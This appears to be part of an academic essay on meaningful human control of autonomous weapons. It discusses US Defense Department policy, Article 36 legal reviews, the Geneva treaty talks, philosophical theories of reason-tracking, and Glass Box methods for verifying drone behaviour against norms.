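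The directive's main safeguard is in block 1. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the development stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the fielding stage. A later version with substantially different algorithms, missions, environments or targets must go through the process again.

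Other provisions belong lower in the grid. The military has to train operators and test weapons against opponents who adapt. Operators need an interface that shows the system's status and a clear procedure for turning functions off. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off or ask for more input. This rule puts a check in block 8 and makes block 5 the backup. It is also hard to reconcile with the Dutch definition, because a weapon that can ask for input is not completely beyond recall.

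For block 2, the Department of Defense requires its testing office and other branches to arrange monitoring after a weapon enters service, to detect changes in design or environment that call for new tests. This institutional oversight continues during the weapon's working life, but it covers the type of weapon rather than each attack, and the department carries it out itself.

Many weapons never reach the senior review. It does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, or supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. The road-clearing drone would probably be exempt if a human chose its targets, even if it chose its own route. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had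 yet been required to undergo the review. Either no weapon had met the criteria by then, or those that did had received waivers. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Congress has begun to act as a forum. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, an enacted law requires the secretary of defense to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Another provision requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. These duties strengthen block 3, but they don't let anyone observe the weapon in action. A Senate bill would go further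 by requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, but it does not spell out what human judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was therefore 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. An annual review could provide the feedback from experience to authorisation that the Dutch leave out, but it could also be used to loosen the rules each year. In a letter to the secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

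CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes a different kind of change. It would treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Under the existing definitions, a weapon could count as semi-autonomous because a person approved every target, even if software had found, ranked and recommended all of them. This problem might not show up in the nine blocks either, because Block 5 would still include an operator, though perhaps one who did little more than agree with the software.

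A supplier can also limit how its product is used, at least for a while. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented. The framework does not cover companies that restrict their own products, although such restrictions work much like a rule in block 1.

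### Article 36 reviews

International law also provides for a check before a weapon is used. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (The organisation Article 36, which coined "meaningful human control", is named after this provision.) The Netherlands is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates that review for weapons that need senior approval.

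The framework does not include these legal reviews among the Dutch instruments. This is surprising because the only instrument it places in block 1 is a mandate with no details about weapons. The Dutch governance layer before use looks much stronger with the legal review added.

Article 36 does not prescribe a method for reviewing new weapons, require a state to publish its findings or let an outside body check them. An autonomous weapon is also harder to review than a rifle, because its lawfulness depends on how its software behaves in places the reviewers may not have considered. A weapon that distinguishes tanks from lorries well in a desert may do so badly in a town. If a software update or a new theatre of war changes the weapon's behaviour, the original finding may no longer hold, so the review has to be repeated or tied to the conditions it assumed.

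### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms-control treaty with 128 parties. They work by consensus, which in practice lets any one state block a decision. In March 2026 the US delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care", which other delegations thought too weak. In September the group of government experts agreed on elements for an instrument but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

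That decision fell to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met from 16 November. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a writer who favours a treaty, reports that the proposal became weaker over the last two days. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text would have had delegates "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text committed delegates only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".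 Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text earlier in the week, but attributes the last objections to Russia alone.

The experts will go on drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the rules should be legally binding, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating legally binding rules on autonomous weapons") also reports. In the framework's terms, each state that would have to answer to a new forum can veto its creation. Until they agree, each state that develops an autonomous weapon will continue to judge for itself whether that weapon is lawful.

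## What must each layer contribute if a system is to follow human reasons?

A state that judges its own weapon lawful still has to make the weapon do what the state decides. For example, the crew of an air-defence battery that can fire without an operator might set it to "weapons free", so that it fires at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. If the government then signs a ceasefire, the battery should hold its fire, even though the same aircraft are overhead on the same courses.

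The example suggests a test for one half of the tracking condition, the requirement that a system respond to the relevant human reasons. The test is whether the system's behaviour would change to match if the relevant human reason changed while the facts around the system stayed the same. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it must do so however many levels of software, models and devices separate the people from the effects.

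### How a reason reaches the machine

Those levels matter because the government's reason for holding fire does not reach the battery directly. With the Dutch instruments, the decision would first change the mission mandate. Staff would then amend the rules of engagement, the crew would change the weapon control status, and the battery would stop firing. Let r be the reason, m the mandate, o the operating rule, p the machine's parameter, e the facts around the machine and b its behaviour. The chain is then:

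m = M(r), o = O(m), p = P(o), b = B(p, e)

The test replaces r with a new reason and keeps e the same. If any step's output stays the same, so does the input to every later step. The behaviour then cannot change and tracking fails, unless the new reason reaches the machine by another route, such as an officer who hears about the ceasefire on the radio and cuts the power.

A link can also pass on only part of a reason. Suppose the ceasefire lets the other side's transport aircraft through but not its fighters. None of the battery's three settings separates the two. Under "weapons tight" the battery would shoot down the transports, and under "weapons hold" it would let most of the fighters through. The battery would do the wrong thing even though every link responded to the change.

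The battery must hold fire after the ceasefire, but it must also defend the city the day before, because a battery that never fired would pass the first test. Nozick's theory of knowledge deals with a similar problem by requiring that someone who knows a thing would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. The battery must also pass a test in which the reasons stay the same and the facts change, for example because the approaching aircraft is an airliner instead of a bomber. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection, so a system that works with probabilities can qualify, but people may have to set a threshold for how reliable its responses must be for a particular purpose.

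This chain is reconstructed from links in Verdiesen's work, but she and her colleagues built the nine-block framework to secure accountability. In describing the three layers, they mention responding to reasons only in the technical layer, where the feedback loop in block 8 should keep the system responsive to its operators' goals and norms. A battery could fully meet that condition even if its operators did not know about a ceasefire.

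### Proximal and distal reasons

To apply the test, people need to know which reasons are relevant, and an action usually has several. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) gives the example of a car that steers right. The driver may intend to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day, and all of these intentions explain the same turn. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this the accordion effect, because a description of an action can stretch to include more of the reasons behind it or shrink to include fewer.

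Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer or brake, are closest to the system's behaviour. Distal reasons are further away, starting with plans and followed by social norms and values. They are usually more complex and affect behaviour through more proximal reasons. For example, a plan to go home affects driving through a series of turns. Only the order of reasons matters on this scale, so someone on Earth who steers a rover away from a crater on Mars has a proximal reason, even though the rover responds about 14 minutes later.

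The scale extends an older model from traffic psychology. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think control in Michon's sense is too easy to achieve. A person who only chose the destination could count as controlling a car whose workings they did not understand, and so could software, although only people can bear responsibility. Their scale extends beyond the driver's plans to the reasons of designers, legislators and society.

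Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the distinction between proximal and distal reasons to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the road. The car responded to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But it could not act on his more distal reason, to arrive safely, when he failed to do so himself. It did not detect the lorry. When he ignored its warnings, it could neither recognise that he was in no position to intervene nor slow down and stop at the side of the road. They conclude that more automation can mean more human control, provided it makes the system respond better to the relevant reasons.

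The scale matches the three layers only roughly, with distal reasons at the top and proximal ones at the bottom. A minister may want one particular convoy stopped within the hour, and a drone operator may care about protecting civilians in general. The layers divide up the work of getting a machine to follow the reasons that the scale orders. For *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) interviewed experts on automated driving and found that normative, strategic, tactical and operational reasons often apply at the same time.

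The scale includes the norms of a society or a state, but it doesn't specify which body decides what those norms are or how the decision reaches the machine. The nine-block framework's designers are therefore only partly right when they complain that the scale leaves out institutions.

### Whose reasons, and what kind?

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the items on the scale, such as intentions, plans and goals, are not strictly reasons. They are closest to motivating reasons, the reasons for which someone acts. In Davidson's account, a motivating reason consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason actually counts in favour of an action, and most philosophers take it to be a fact. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason.

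Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition has to concern normative reasons. The condition derives from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which is meant to explain, among other things, why a drug addict may lack control. The addict acts on motivating reasons, wanting the drug and believing that taking it will satisfy the desire, but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

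The difference between motivating and normative reasons would matter for a weapon. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a school, believing it is an arms depot. A weapon that could recognise a school might catch this factual mistake whichever kind of reason it followed. But if the commander knows it is a school and thinks this does not matter, a weapon would strike if it followed the commander's motivating reasons rather than the normative ones.

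Veluwenkamp's reading also complicates the ceasefire test, because if reasons are facts, a reason cannot change while every fact stays fixed. The test still works because it holds fixed only the facts around the machine, and the ceasefire is a fact about what two governments did elsewhere.

Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that identifying the people whose reasons a system tracks helps to determine who controls it. This assumes that reasons belong to particular people. Some do. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, that reason is agent-relative. But if I should visit her because it would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral and applies to anyone who could do the same. The argument then runs as follows:

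1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part, because the operator's reasons are also the designer's and everyone else's.
4. So meaningful human control is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral, such as classical utilitarianism.

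Veluwenkamp gives defenders of meaningful human control three options. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would mean rejecting a popular family of moral theories. They could track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. The third option, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to give up the second premise and base responsibility entirely on the tracing condition, which requires somebody to understand the system and their own responsibility for it.

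It also suits a layered model, which separates the decision about what a machine should respond to from the decision about who must answer for it. But it leaves open whose reasons the machine should follow. Even if the reason to spare civilians applies equally to everyone, people disagree about who is a civilian and how much risk to civilians is acceptable, so somebody's judgement about the reasons has to prevail.

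### The work of each layer

The governance layer must settle whose judgement prevails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the answer depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. They suggest, for example, that an automated car should follow the traffic rules and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. They also think that a robot in a hospital should respond more strongly to signs of distress than one in a shop. An engineer who decided how much more strongly would be setting a standard of care for patients without the authority to do so.

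Institutions can also reduce what the machine has to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane. Building that lane is a decision for the governance layer, and it may improve tracking more than another year of work on the car's software.

The socio-technical layer has to turn decisions into instructions that people understand and can revise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but the same gauge does not track it for a new crew that hasn't been told. Whether a machine tracks something can therefore depend on what the people around it know. Programmers share this layer's task because they have to understand an instruction in the same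 way as the officer who wrote it.

People in this layer also have to notice when an instruction no longer serves its purpose. If the rules of engagement forbid fire within 500 metres of a hospital and the hospital moves into a school, a machine with the old coordinates will keep protecting an empty building. An operator can see the problem and ask for a change if they know why the rule exists, but probably not if they know only the coordinates.

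The technical layer must make the machine's behaviour sensitive to both the instructions and the facts. Suryana argues that tracking has to operate in every component of an automated vehicle's decision-making, from perception and prediction to evaluation and control. A car that gives a cyclist's safety the right weight can still fail because it did not see the cyclist. Suryana's approach expresses people's reasons in machine-readable form and adds a supervisory layer that evaluates possible paths against them. This layer works alongside the existing planning and control software, so engineers do not have to design a new controller.

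None of this requires the machine to understand morality. To the objection that a system would need considerable intelligence to recognise reasons and spot conflicts between them, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the system includes people as well as devices, so a human or a clever piece of design can do this. Their reply is fair for a car with an attentive driver but weaker for a machine that operates alone, because its designers must anticipate whatever a person would have recognised.

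### What changes between launch and review

The same reconstruction gives each block a tracking task of its own:

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Decide whose judgement counts and which reasons prevail in a conflict. | Change the decision when circumstances change, and make sure that the people below hear of it. | Ask whether the reasons themselves were good, and amend the mandate if not. |
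| Socio-technical | Write instructions that operators and programmers understand in the same way. | Revise the instructions, and notice when they stop serving their purpose. | Compare what the system did with the purpose of the instructions as well as their wording. |
| Technical | Provide settings fine enough to express the instructions. | Respond to new settings and new facts. | Record what the system responded to. |

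If nobody can update a system after launch, it tracks only the reasons people held when they launched it. A weapon that searches an area for four hours might respond well to everything it finds there, but it cannot respond to a ceasefire declared during the search. This may not matter much over four hours, but a landmine can still be following wartime reasons decades after the war has ended.

People can partly make up for this with instructions given beforehand. They might tell the weapon to stop at midnight, when a truce is due to begin, or to stop unless it receives a fresh authorisation every half hour. Requiring regular authorisation covers changes that nobody foresaw, which a fixed stopping time can't do, but it also lets an enemy switch the weapon off by jamming its radio. An armed force that rejects the requirement because of this risk accepts that the weapon may act on reasons that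 are out of date.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* distinguishes two ways an automated vehicle's behaviour can change during its working life. In explicit distal updating, designers, regulators or society deliberately change how the vehicle works. Implicit proximal updating happens as the driver gains experience and the vehicle's software learns. The paper assumes that a vehicle that learns will get better at following human reasons. That is optimistic, because learning has this effect only if somebody checks what the vehicle has learned to respond to. One image classifier, for example, learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behind them.

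Updates that depend on a review are slower. According to Verdiesen, political accountability usually comes after a mission or a serious incident, legal accountability after a violation, and professional accountability after somebody breaks a code of conduct or an internal rule. A machine that relies on these processes for corrections will keep making the same mistake until an inquiry finds it.

### Three people behind a rock

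An invented case in Verdiesen's thesis illustrates where tracking can fail. A road-clearing drone detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers it is protecting. Its software recognises three people's faces and identifies them, with 99% confidence, as members of an opposing group who are aiming weapons at the soldiers. The drone attacks. The ministry of defence later discovers that the confidence level was 100% for two of the people but only 97% for the third. Outside auditors find that the drone compared the group's average with the 99% threshold, when it should have checked each person.

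The technical fault gets worse as the group gets larger. If everyone else in a group of n people scores 100, one person can score as low as 100 − n and the average will still be 99. For three people that lowest score is 97, the score in the case. For ten people it is 90, and for fifty it is 50, so the drone could attack someone it had a 50% chance of having misidentified.

An engineer who only changed the threshold might miss this fault, because the drone does respond to the number it receives and would have held its fire at 99.5%. To find the fault, the engineer would have to change the reason behind the number, from "be sure about the group" to "be sure about each person". The drone would behave the same way in both cases, because its software cannot represent the difference. A check on the lowest score would represent that difference, and with a lowest score of 97 the drone would not have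 attacked.

The fault may have begun in the socio-technical layer. Verdiesen calls the attack a deviation from the criteria, which implies that the threshold applied to each person, but she does not give the wording of the instruction. If the officers wrote "each person", the programmers misread or ignored it. If they wrote only "99% confidence", the programmers had to guess whether it applied to each person. The framework has no block for either mistake, because its middle row covers only operators.

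The governance layer has to supply the justification for checking each person individually, and that justification is less obvious than it looks. Suppose facial recognition scores are accurate probabilities, which is a generous assumption. With scores of 97, 100 and 100, the expected number of misidentified people is 0.03. It is also 0.03 with three scores of 99, which would pass an individual check. The chance of at least one mistake is 3% in the first case and 2.97% in the second. Someone who cared only about the total number of mistakes would have almost no reason to prefer the individual check.

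The case for checking each person individually is that being sure about two people does not justify killing a third. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions similarly requires forces to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. A programmer who chooses between average and minimum confidence is therefore choosing between two moral principles, probably without realising it.

Under Verdiesen's proposal, the findings lead to a technical modification, and a committee that conducts Article 36 weapon reviews examines the modified drone before it flies again. This would repair the drone, but if the cause was a loosely worded instruction, another supplier could make the same mistake with the next one, so somebody also has to rewrite the instruction. Verdiesen presents the case as a toy example and says the feedback process still needs validation.

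### Good accountability, poor tracking

Accountability works almost perfectly in this case. The drone keeps records, the ministry examines them, independent auditors find the cause, and engineers correct it. But all of this happens after the drone has attacked someone it should have left alone. A system can therefore meet every condition in the framework's right-hand column and still follow the wrong reason each time somebody uses it in a new way.

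Accountability can improve tracking only through people, and only if they have the time and means to change what the machine does. The prospect of an inquiry might have led an officer or a programmer to ask what the 99% referred to, but it has no effect on the drone. Accountability helps most with frequent small errors, because each review can prevent many more of them, and least with a rare error that kills people the first time it occurs.

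Conversely, a machine might respond well to every relevant reason even though nobody understood it or would answer for it. Whether a system follows human reasons and whether somebody is responsible for it are separate questions that need different evidence. In Suryana's driving simulator experiments, behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking, at the level of particular events on the road, but could not establish whether the tracing condition held.

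### What if the reasons are bad?

A chain that passes on reasons faithfully will pass on bad ones too. If a government decides to bomb a market, perfect tracking from that decision to the weapon makes the crime easier. Human links in the chain can sometimes prevent this, as when a soldier refuses an unlawful order. From this point of view, a link that does not respond to a change in the reasons may be the system's most valuable safeguard.

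Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still do wrong, since they never claimed that such control makes a system good. Veluwenkamp's reading allows a stronger reply. If the relevant reasons are normative, a missile that obeys a government's order to bomb a market is not tracking them, however well it follows the government's wishes. The commander or minister who gave the order would still be responsible under the tracing condition.

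The stronger reply depends on somebody recognising that the order is bad. A legal adviser, a court or a fixed limit in the software could block it, but each of them could also block a good change, including the ceasefire. To reduce this problem, an armed force could require several people to agree before a weapon may fire more freely, but allow any one of them to restrict it. This would let the ceasefire through quickly and slow down the order to bomb the market. It would work less well for the air-defence battery, where a mistaken order to hold fire could lead to as many deaths as a mistaken order to shoot.

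### When reasons conflict

Reasons from different layers can also pull a machine in opposite directions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple algorithm as an illustration:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

In a thought experiment, two drivers are out on a foggy night. Lucy prefers to steer, and her car lets her until she is about to hit a wreck, then swerves around it. Her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John comes to the same wreck and wants to drive past without helping. His car takes over the controls, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest. The legal duty to rescue is more distal than John's plan for the evening, so it takes precedence.

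Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend that cars behave like John's. They say that a different algorithm could give more weight to the driver's freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. However, their rules assume that the more distal reason, the one further from the action, should prevail, and that reason is not always the more important one. For example, a rule against crossing a solid white line is more distal than a driver's intention to swerve, but the intention matters more if the driver is swerving to avoid a child.

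Protecting life is an even more distal reason, so it should override the rule about the line. But the first rule blocks any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, and leaves unclear whether an overridden reason can still block others. Taken literally, it would stop the car from crossing the line to save the child. A better procedure would start with the most distal reason and work toward the proximal ones, discarding each reason that conflicts with one already accepted. The car would then accept the protection of life, discard the rule about the line, and swerve.

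That procedure gives great weight to whatever is at the top, and a value as general as protecting life conflicts to some degree with driving at all. Before a machine could use that value, people would have to decide how much risk to life is acceptable, to whom, and for what purpose.

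## How are values turned into requirements that can be checked, and has this been tested?

A value such as protecting life has to be made more specific before anyone can check whether a machine respects it. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, proposed a two-stage method for this. In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into norms, which are rules concrete enough to require or forbid particular conduct, and then translate the norms into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, they check whether the system meets those requirements. The requirements form a "glass box" around the system, so its limits are visible even if its internal workings are not.

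This is useful when people cannot inspect the system, perhaps because it is too complex to explain or because its supplier guards trade secrets. Companies also make opaque decisions, so auditors check what a company does rather than what its managers were thinking. Verdiesen added the Glass Box to the nine-block framework, hoping to fill its two gaps during use, the lack of a monitor in block 2 and the lack of ongoing control in block 5.

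### From fairness to a mortgage rule

Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of a system that should decide fairly on mortgages. Fairness could mean treating the bank and the customer fairly, treating customers fairly relative to each other, or being fair over time, so that the bank does not change its policy without warning. Each meaning needs its own norms. For fairness between bank and customer, one norm might be to grant any mortgage below 70% of what the property would fetch in a forced sale, because the bank could then recover its money. Another might be to grant any mortgage with monthly payments below 30% of the customer's expected income.

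The 30% norm only forbids the bank from refusing people whose payments would be below 30% of their income. The bank can still lend to a rich customer whose payments would come to 40%. A neural network could make the decisions, as long as they stay within the norms.

Fairness can also conflict with privacy. A couple expecting a child may plan to work part-time and live on 75% of their present income. The bank would like to know this, but the couple may consider it private. A compromise is to give the bank the data the tax agency has and nothing more. The matching requirement is that only this kind of data enters the system, which is easy to check. It does not fully protect the couple, because a model could still estimate from their ages and marital status how likely they are to have a child.

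The suggested norm for fairness between customers is that people in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within $100 of each other, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. Aler Tubella and colleagues warn that the choice of criteria can introduce bias. For example, comparing expected income over ten years would favour people with permanent jobs.

Combining this norm with the 30% rule causes a further problem. Suppose a customer earns $3,000 a month and would pay $890, or 29.7%, so the bank must lend. Another customer of the same age wants the same loan but earns $2,950, so the payments would take 30.2%. The 30% rule would let the bank refuse, but because the two customers are similar, it must lend to both. A customer who earns $2,900 is similar to the one who earns $2,950, and so on down the income scale. With enough customers in between,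 the bank would have to lend to people who cannot possibly repay. This unwanted result would be hard to foresee from a general promise to be fair.

### What "counts as" means

The method links concrete norms to abstract ones with statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C". The philosopher John Searle used this form to explain how institutions create facts. For example, a printed piece of paper counts as money in a particular country. In the mortgage case, giving the bank only tax data counts as respecting the customer's privacy.

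Logicians have formalised this relation in several ways. A simple version is:

□_C (X → Y)

This means that in every situation within context C, if X is true, then Y is true. Meeting the concrete norm is therefore enough to meet the abstract one, but only in that context. A hospital that applied the same tax-data rule to its patients would do little to protect their privacy, because the sensitive information there is medical.

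A second relation, "for the sake of", links each requirement to the norm or value that justifies it. The mortgage system accepts only tax data for the sake of the privacy norm. If the tax agency later starts collecting medical records, somebody who knows the reason for the requirement can see that it no longer protects privacy.

### What makes a norm checkable

A norm is enforceable only if a machine can check it at any moment with the time and resources available. Some norms are easy to build into a system but hard to monitor. For example, a bank could train a neural network on its past decisions so that it treats similar customers alike, but it would be much harder to show that no decision ever differs from similar ones by more than a certain percentage.

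One way to monitor this would be to compare every decision with every other. For n decisions, that takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 50 million for 10,000 mortgages. Aler Tubella and colleagues consider this method very inefficient. But a computer could manage 50 million simple comparisons, so the greater difficulty is deciding which customers are similar, which they mention in passing.

The limits must also be neither too tight nor too loose. Suppose a norm caps mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate. When that rate is 4%, the bank can charge up to 6%, but when it falls to zero the bank cannot charge any interest. A cap set two percentage points above the central bank's rate would also allow 6% when the rate is 4%, and a workable 2% when it is zero. Aler Tubella and colleagues worry that this rule may be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

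### Three norms for a surveillance drone

Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, applied the method to an unarmed military drone that flies over an area to gather intelligence. They used three norms for its flight path:

- a: the drone stays inside its area of operation.
- z: it does not cross the restricted operating zone.
- e: it avoids the electronic-warfare threat.

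The method treats the drone as a black box, partly because manufacturers often keep their software secret and partly because the people checking it may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. The method also covers the people around the drone. A norm can require operators to carry out a safety check, obtain approval or review the images afterwards. Because norms depend on context, the organisation has to reconsider them whenever it uses a drone in a new place or for a new purpose.

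Aler Tubella and Dignum (2019), in *The Glass Box Approach*, formalised how the results of such checks at the bottom of the hierarchy determine the results at higher levels. Observers first mark the simplest statements as true or false. The counts-as relations then determine which norms the system has followed and, above them, which values.

The three drone norms came from existing rules at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, so the example has no value at the top. To see how the calculation would work, suppose that the armed forces add two rules for this mission, C. Following all three norms counts as respecting the mission's limits, L. Respecting those limits with prior approval, p, counts as authorised use, U:

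□_C ((a ∧ z ∧ e) → L)

□_C ((L ∧ p) → U)

The symbol ∧ means "and". If the flight record shows that a, z and e are true, then L is true. If an officer also approved the mission, U is true.

A violation is less straightforward. If the drone crosses the restricted zone, z is false, and so is the combination a ∧ z ∧ e. But the first rule says only that following the three norms is enough for L. It does not say that L is false otherwise. To reach that conclusion, people must add the assumption that there is no other way to respect the limits:

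L ↔ (a ∧ z ∧ e)

This assumption is reasonable for a restricted zone, where the armed forces can decide what respecting it means. It is more doubtful for a value such as privacy, because there are probably more ways to respect privacy than anyone could list. A system that fails the listed checks may still respect the value, though this has not been shown.

A true-or-false result also doesn't show how serious a violation was. U has the same value whether the drone was in the zone for two seconds or an hour. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) partly addresses this by expressing compliance as the degree to which a system fulfils the relevant requirements. It carries out the interpretation stage with a graph of norms, each of which connects a value, a subject and a circumstance or action. Software can check some of the requirements, but people have to assess others, such as those about documentation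 or how an organisation works.

### Running a violation through a Petri net

Verdiesen and colleagues modelled the planning and debriefing of a drone mission as a Petri net, a kind of diagram for processes in which some steps run in parallel and others have to wait. Circles called places stand for conditions, boxes called transitions stand for events, and tokens in the places show which conditions currently hold. A transition can fire only when the places leading into it contain the tokens it needs. It removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places it leads to. If M(p) is the number of tokens in place p before transition t fires, the number afterwards is:

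M′(p) = M(p) − I(p, t) + O(p, t)

Here I(p, t) is the number of tokens that t takes from p, and O(p, t) is the number it adds to p. The transition can fire only if M(p) ≥ I(p, t) for every place p. For example, "fly the mission" might need one token in "mission approved" and one in "drone available". If no drone is available, an approved mission waits until another crew returns one. In a coloured Petri net, the type used here, tokens also carry data, such as the result of a check.

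The planning net begins with the map and the weather. If there is no map, the planners request one, and if the weather is bad, they replan the mission. They then check the three criteria. If nobody knows the boundaries of the area of operation, for example, the process loops back until somebody supplies them. The next steps are to calculate the flight path, approve the mission and request a drone. After the flight, the drone goes back into the pool.

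The criteria are checked before the path is calculated, so the check mainly shows that the planners have the information they need. The published description has no separate step for comparing the finished path with the boundaries, although the officer who approves the mission could do this.

Now take the road-clearing drone whose jamming threat moved, so that it made a detour through the restricted zone. In a slightly simplified version of the net, the debriefing would go as follows:

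1. After landing, one token goes to "criteria to check" and another to "flight path to check", so both checks can proceed at once.
2. An evaluator compares the recorded path with the area of operation. The drone stayed inside, so the first token moves on.
3. The evaluator finds that the path crossed the restricted zone. The token takes the branch that records a violation.
4. The evaluator finds that the drone avoided the jammer, and the token moves on to the report.
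5. Meanwhile, a comparison of the recorded path with the planned one reveals the detour, and the second token takes this result to the report.
6. "Draft the debrief report" needs both tokens. It fires, and the report records a violation of norm z and a deviation from the plan.

The combination of results can suggest whom to question:

| | The drone followed the plan | The drone left the plan |
|---|---|---|
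| It kept all three norms | There is no violation to explain. | The detour broke no norm, but may still need an explanation. |
| It broke a norm | The plan or the coordinates were probably wrong, so the planners should explain. | Something went wrong in flight, so the supplier and the operator should explain. |

However, the report does not explain why the drone entered the zone. The drone could not follow its original route without flying into the jammer, and the model does not rank the three norms, so it cannot determine which one should give way. *Beyond the Digital Judge* similarly criticises checking compliance after the event, because breaking a rule is sometimes desirable and a system that does not understand the reasons will treat every breach alike. The report would record a drone that crossed the zone to avoid capture in the same way as one that crossed it because of a faulty compass.

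*CAVA*, a newer paper by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, proposes a method based on argumentation for agents that have to act in context when values conflict and several strategies are valid. Andreas Theodorou, who co-wrote it, also helped to develop the Glass Box.

The evidence for the check may be weak as well. If the flight record comes from the drone's own satellite navigation, a jammer could corrupt it where norms z and e matter most. The evaluator also needs to know where the jammer was during the flight. If it had moved since the morning's plan, an evaluator using the plan's coordinates might conclude that the drone had made a pointless detour. An independent radar track would help with the first problem, and a time-stamped record of the jammer's position would help with the second.

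### Who is the actor?

In Verdiesen's version of the example, the drone is the actor in block 6, its flight path is the conduct in block 9 and the mission debrief is the forum in block 3. This does not fit Bovens's definition of accountability, which the framework otherwise follows, because a drone cannot be obliged to explain or justify anything. The debrief is also a meeting within the armed forces that need not have the power to impose consequences.

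Block 6 could easily include a person, such as the officer who approved the mission. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which people draw up before they deploy an autonomous system, to make moral and legal responsibility possible. Such a directive could name the person who accepted each of the three norms and who must answer if the drone breaks it.

### Do the gaps during use remain?

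The Glass Box seems to fill the middle column of the grid. The interpretation stage fills the first column, with values in block 1, norms in block 4 and requirements in block 7. The observation stage adds monitoring in block 2 and verification in block 8, and block 5 becomes the black box. The last column contains the review.

In the drone example, however, the monitoring in block 2 consists of coordinates for the zone, the threat and the area of operation. The verification in block 8 is a manual check of the flight path after the drone has landed. The two "during" blocks therefore cover preparation before the flight and inspection after it.

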